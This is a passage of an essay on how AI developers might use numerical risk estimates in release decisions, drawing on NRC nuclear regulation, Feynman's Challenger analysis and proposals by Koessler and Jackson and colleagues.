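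Experts would want to know why the estimates differ. Perhaps the high figure assumes that criminals can get around a safeguard that the company's testers have failed to break. That would be a good reason to give the low figure more weight, but the experts would have to be about 91% sure that the low figure is right to justify release. At 80%, the expected loss from releasing would still be about twice that from waiting. Since software professionals tend to be overconfident, a developer should be wary of an expert whose stated confidence barely reaches 91%.

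Both approaches might lead the developer to look for more evidence. If the two ends of the range are equally likely and a test could show which is right, the test is worth running as long as it costs less than 45% of what a full delay would cost, because half the time it would let the developer release at the lower risk.

How much worse a catastrophe would be than a delay matters as much as the probability of catastrophe. If a catastrophe were only 1,000 times as bad as a delay, nearly the whole range of probabilities would support release. At 100,000 times as bad, nearly all of it would support waiting. Choosing a ratio requires putting a value on things like human lives and the benefits of a new AI model. Technical knowledge alone can't supply those values, so AI experts have no special authority over them. Society has not agreed on them in other industries either. Koessler and colleagues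 cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country.

### Nuclear power

American nuclear regulators have spent decades working out how far to rely on calculated risk. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) based most of its early rules on experience, testing and expert judgment. Engineers imagined specific accidents and required reactors to have systems that could cope with them. The NRC's *Risk Assessment in Regulation* describes this approach as asking what can go wrong and what the consequences would be. The agency now also asks how likely each accident is.

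The first systematic estimates of the probability of reactor accidents appeared in 1975. By the end of the century, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wanted to use such estimates more. Its *Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Regulation* (1999) defines a "risk-based" decision as one that rests only on the numerical results of a risk assessment, and a "risk-informed" decision as one in which regulators consider those results together with other factors, such as safety margins. The NRC endorsed the risk-informed approach and rejected the risk-based one, although it still allowed the use of probability calculations to show that a plant met certain criteria, such as limits on radiation doses.

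Its main reason was that the calculations are uncertain, in part because they may be incomplete. A calculation includes only the accidents that somebody thought of. If the listed accidents have a combined probability of 2 in 100,000 and the missing ones add 9 in 100,000, a plant that appears to be well below a limit of 1 in 10,000 is actually above it.

The same question came up again when the NRC wrote Part 53, a new set of rules for advanced reactors. A draft would have made the agency's numerical goals for public health binding. In 2024 the NRC's commissioners rejected this and told staff to have each applicant propose its own measure of the plant's total risk, explain the method and show that the design meets that measure. In comments released by the NRC, one commissioner objected that the agency had meant the goals to apply to nuclear power generally and not to individual plants. The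 Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Charts a Path Forward on Part 53* adds the practical objection that the health effects are too small to measure while a plant is running, so no operator could have shown that it was complying.

The NRC approved the final rule in March 2026. According to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), risk calculations are now central to safety classification, emergency planning and security planning for plants that choose this route, but operators do not have to prove continuously that they are meeting their risk objectives. Risk calculations have gained influence for half a century, but they have not become the only basis for decisions.

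AI developers have a stronger reason than the NRC to distrust numerical risk estimates. Jackson and colleagues point out that engineers can specify and bound the ways a reactor fails, but a general-purpose AI system can fail in far more ways than anyone can list. Still, the NRC's practice is a poor argument for giving developers discretion, because the NRC has binding requirements for things like backup safety systems even when it declines to rely on a calculation alone. An AI developer that adopts the phrase "risk-informed" without similar requirements would be relying on uncertain numbers and its own judgment.

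### The estimates before the Challenger accident

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official investigation's report, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

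Feynman found similar disagreement about the main engines, which worked properly on Challenger's last flight.

| Who made the estimate | Chance of engine failure |
|---|---|
| NASA managers | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

The people with the most reason to defend the programme or the product gave the lowest estimates of risk. That does not prove that their interests caused the difference, and Feynman thought the shuttle managers might have sincerely believed their estimate.

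All 24 earlier shuttle missions had returned safely, but this was only weak evidence for the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000. There was a 79% chance of 24 safe returns even if the risk was 1 in 100, compared with near certainty if it was 1 in 100,000. The programme eventually flew 135 missions and lost two shuttles, or about one every 68 missions.

Other rockets provided better evidence. A range safety officer had found that 121 of nearly 2,900 solid-fuel rockets had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature designs, and that special care might bring the figure a little below 1 in 100. NASA officials set this record aside because the rockets had carried no people, and they contrasted numerical probabilities with "engineering judgment". A crude historical average would have been much closer to the truth than the managers' judgment.

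NASA also misused a formal model. Hot gas had eroded some of the rubber seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights. Analysts fitted a curve to data on how heat wore away a similar material, but some data points were twice as high as the curve and others half as high. Officials also claimed a safety factor of three because the erosion had reached only a third of the depth at which a seal had failed in a test. Feynman objected that the designers had not expected the seals to erode at all, so the damage was a sign that nobody fully understood what was happening.

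NASA had fixed rules but gradually relaxed them, so they did not prevent these problems. At first, engineers could approve an engine for a given running time only if two test engines had run for twice as long without failing. They later applied the rule to individual parts. When some turbine blades cracked after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, NASA made 1,375 seconds the limit, although keeping the factor of two would have made it about 690. Some then argued that a crack was not a failure unless the blade broke completely. According to Feynman, the criteria changed because engineers could not work fast enough to meet the original ones and still keep to the launch schedule.

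Before the Challenger launch, the engineers' judgment was good but the managers' was terrible, so the case does not show whether judgment or calculation is better. An AI developer can learn more from how NASA treated unwelcome evidence. NASA accepted damage because earlier flights had survived it, and a company could make the same mistake by treating several uneventful releases as proof that the next is safe.

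### Should a calculated risk be binding?

Some of the case for a binding limit comes from NASA's experience. A company that has finished an expensive product has a strong incentive to decide that the remaining risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues argue that setting the limit in advance can prevent the company from doing this, and can also ensure that somebody acts on a risk estimate. Outsiders could check the estimate against the limit, and would notice if the company changed the limit just before a release.

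A limit on risk has other advantages over a limit on capabilities. A company can apply the same standard to cyberattacks and biological weapons, so it does not spend heavily on a small danger while neglecting a larger one. Developers also remain free to find cheaper or better safeguards. And a limit of 1 in 10,000 keeps its meaning as capabilities improve, whereas a benchmark can become too easy, although analysts would have to update the risk calculation.

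The most serious objection is that a binding limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates, and uncertain calculations make this easy. Suppose an attack has five steps, each with a 50% chance of success. The overall chance is about 3%. If the assessors lower each figure to 32%, it falls to about 0.3%. No single change looks outrageous, but together they reduce the estimated risk roughly tenfold. In the earlier example, that would bring an estimate of 1 in 1,000 down to the limit.

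Koessler and colleagues suggest having different people assess each step, bringing in outside assessors and letting regulators check the results. Separate assessors would find it harder to aim for a particular total, but they could still all be too optimistic. Checking would also take regulators a lot of work and expertise, and they might have to make their own estimates.

A company can also obey a limit while increasing the total risk. Ten releases a year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, add up to about a 1 in 1,000 chance a year. The total can also exceed the limit if a company divides one danger into ten categories and applies the full limit to each. American regulators once set separate limits for rocket launches of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast, then replaced them with a combined limit of 100 in a million. An AI rule would have to specify which harms,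 releases and periods it covers.

These problems might be manageable if the estimates were good. But when estimates vary by a factor of 100, a decision made under a strict rule depends mostly on the assumptions of whoever made the calculation.

### Should it inform the decision?

Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies define an acceptable level of risk, use risk models to work out which capabilities would raise risk above that level, and set capability thresholds accordingly. For now, they recommend basing release decisions mainly on these thresholds, because tests of what a model can do are less uncertain than estimates of harm. Companies could also consider risk estimates directly, alongside other factors, and give them more weight if they become more reliable.

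This approach can use a rough estimate, which may be too uncertain to justify a release but still show that a capability threshold is far too high. Crossing a risk limit could also trigger a fixed consequence short of a ban, such as further external testing or a requirement to notify the board or a regulator, which might have the power to veto the release. Companies would then have less incentive to hide a high estimate, although one in a hurry would still want to avoid the extra scrutiny.

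The drawback is that a company can ignore a risk estimate that only informs its decision. Under Koessler and colleagues' proposal, a company could learn that a capability threshold allows too much risk and keep the threshold anyway, because the capability is very useful or because there are good reasons to distrust the estimate. Either reason might be sound, but a company that wants to release a model can nearly always cite benefits, and the estimates are uncertain enough that it can nearly always question them too.

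Britain's nuclear industry compromises by using numerical limits for clear cases and judgment for the rest. It treats a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Many industries that set two limits require operators in the middle band to keep reducing the risk until the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Critics call this middle standard vague, and in AI a very uncertain estimate could span all three bands.

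Since 2024, there have been proposals to make risk thresholds more precise. Jackson and colleagues describe one that uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes in which the probability of each event depends on the events leading to it. A calculated probability of a serious AI-enabled cyberattack above a set limit could trigger an audit or a pause in deployment. The network makes assumptions about causes explicit, but as causes are added, it quickly needs more probabilities than experts can supply. An event with ten possible causes, each either present or absent, can require 1,024 separate probabilities. A standard network also can't represent feedback loops, such as attackers and defenders repeatedly adapting to each other.

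Governments have been slower to set limits on probability. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, counts a risk as catastrophic if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and requires developers to publish how they assess such risks. The definition sets a minimum size for the harm but no probability at which a developer has to stop.

### Should structured judgment decide?

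The best argument for leaving the decision to experts is that they can respond to dangers the rules don't cover. OpenAI's capability thresholds, for example, did not require it to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. Experts can also recognise when a test no longer measures anything useful, while a fixed rule stays in force until somebody changes it.

NASA's managers also relied on judgment, so it is essential that expert judgment be structured and independent. Assessors could record their estimates separately before any discussion and name the evidence that would change their minds. The shuttle programme's flight software is a good example of outside review. A separate group tested each new version as a hostile customer would, and staff investigated every error the group found to prevent similar ones. The group had found unexpected errors only about six times. Feynman thought this system was excellent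 and saw no sign of the gradual lowering of standards he had found elsewhere, although managers had recently proposed cutting back the tests to save money.

Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop wanted a similar separation for AI. Some thought that developers should have to produce the basic risk models and that outsiders should be free to challenge or extend them using their own information. An organisation that sells services to a developer should not later audit it, and assigning reviewers at random would make it harder for a developer to choose sympathetic ones.

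The strongest reply is that outside reviewers may know no more than the company does about the probability of a catastrophe. They can notice a missing argument, a biased survey or a relaxed standard, but like the company, they lack feedback on disasters. They can also come under pressure. Workshop participants noted that governments have influenced the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which has often understated how fast the climate would change. AI companies and governments competing over AI would have strong reasons to influence a similar panel.

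Independent review is still worth having because it can counter bias, even though the reviewers may not know the true risk either. If the evidence supports anything from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, a company's own assessors may settle on the figure that allows the launch. Reviewers with nothing to gain from the launch can require the company to justify favouring the low end. This would work best if the company had to answer them before release. At NASA, investigators compared the engineers' and managers' estimates only after seven people had died.
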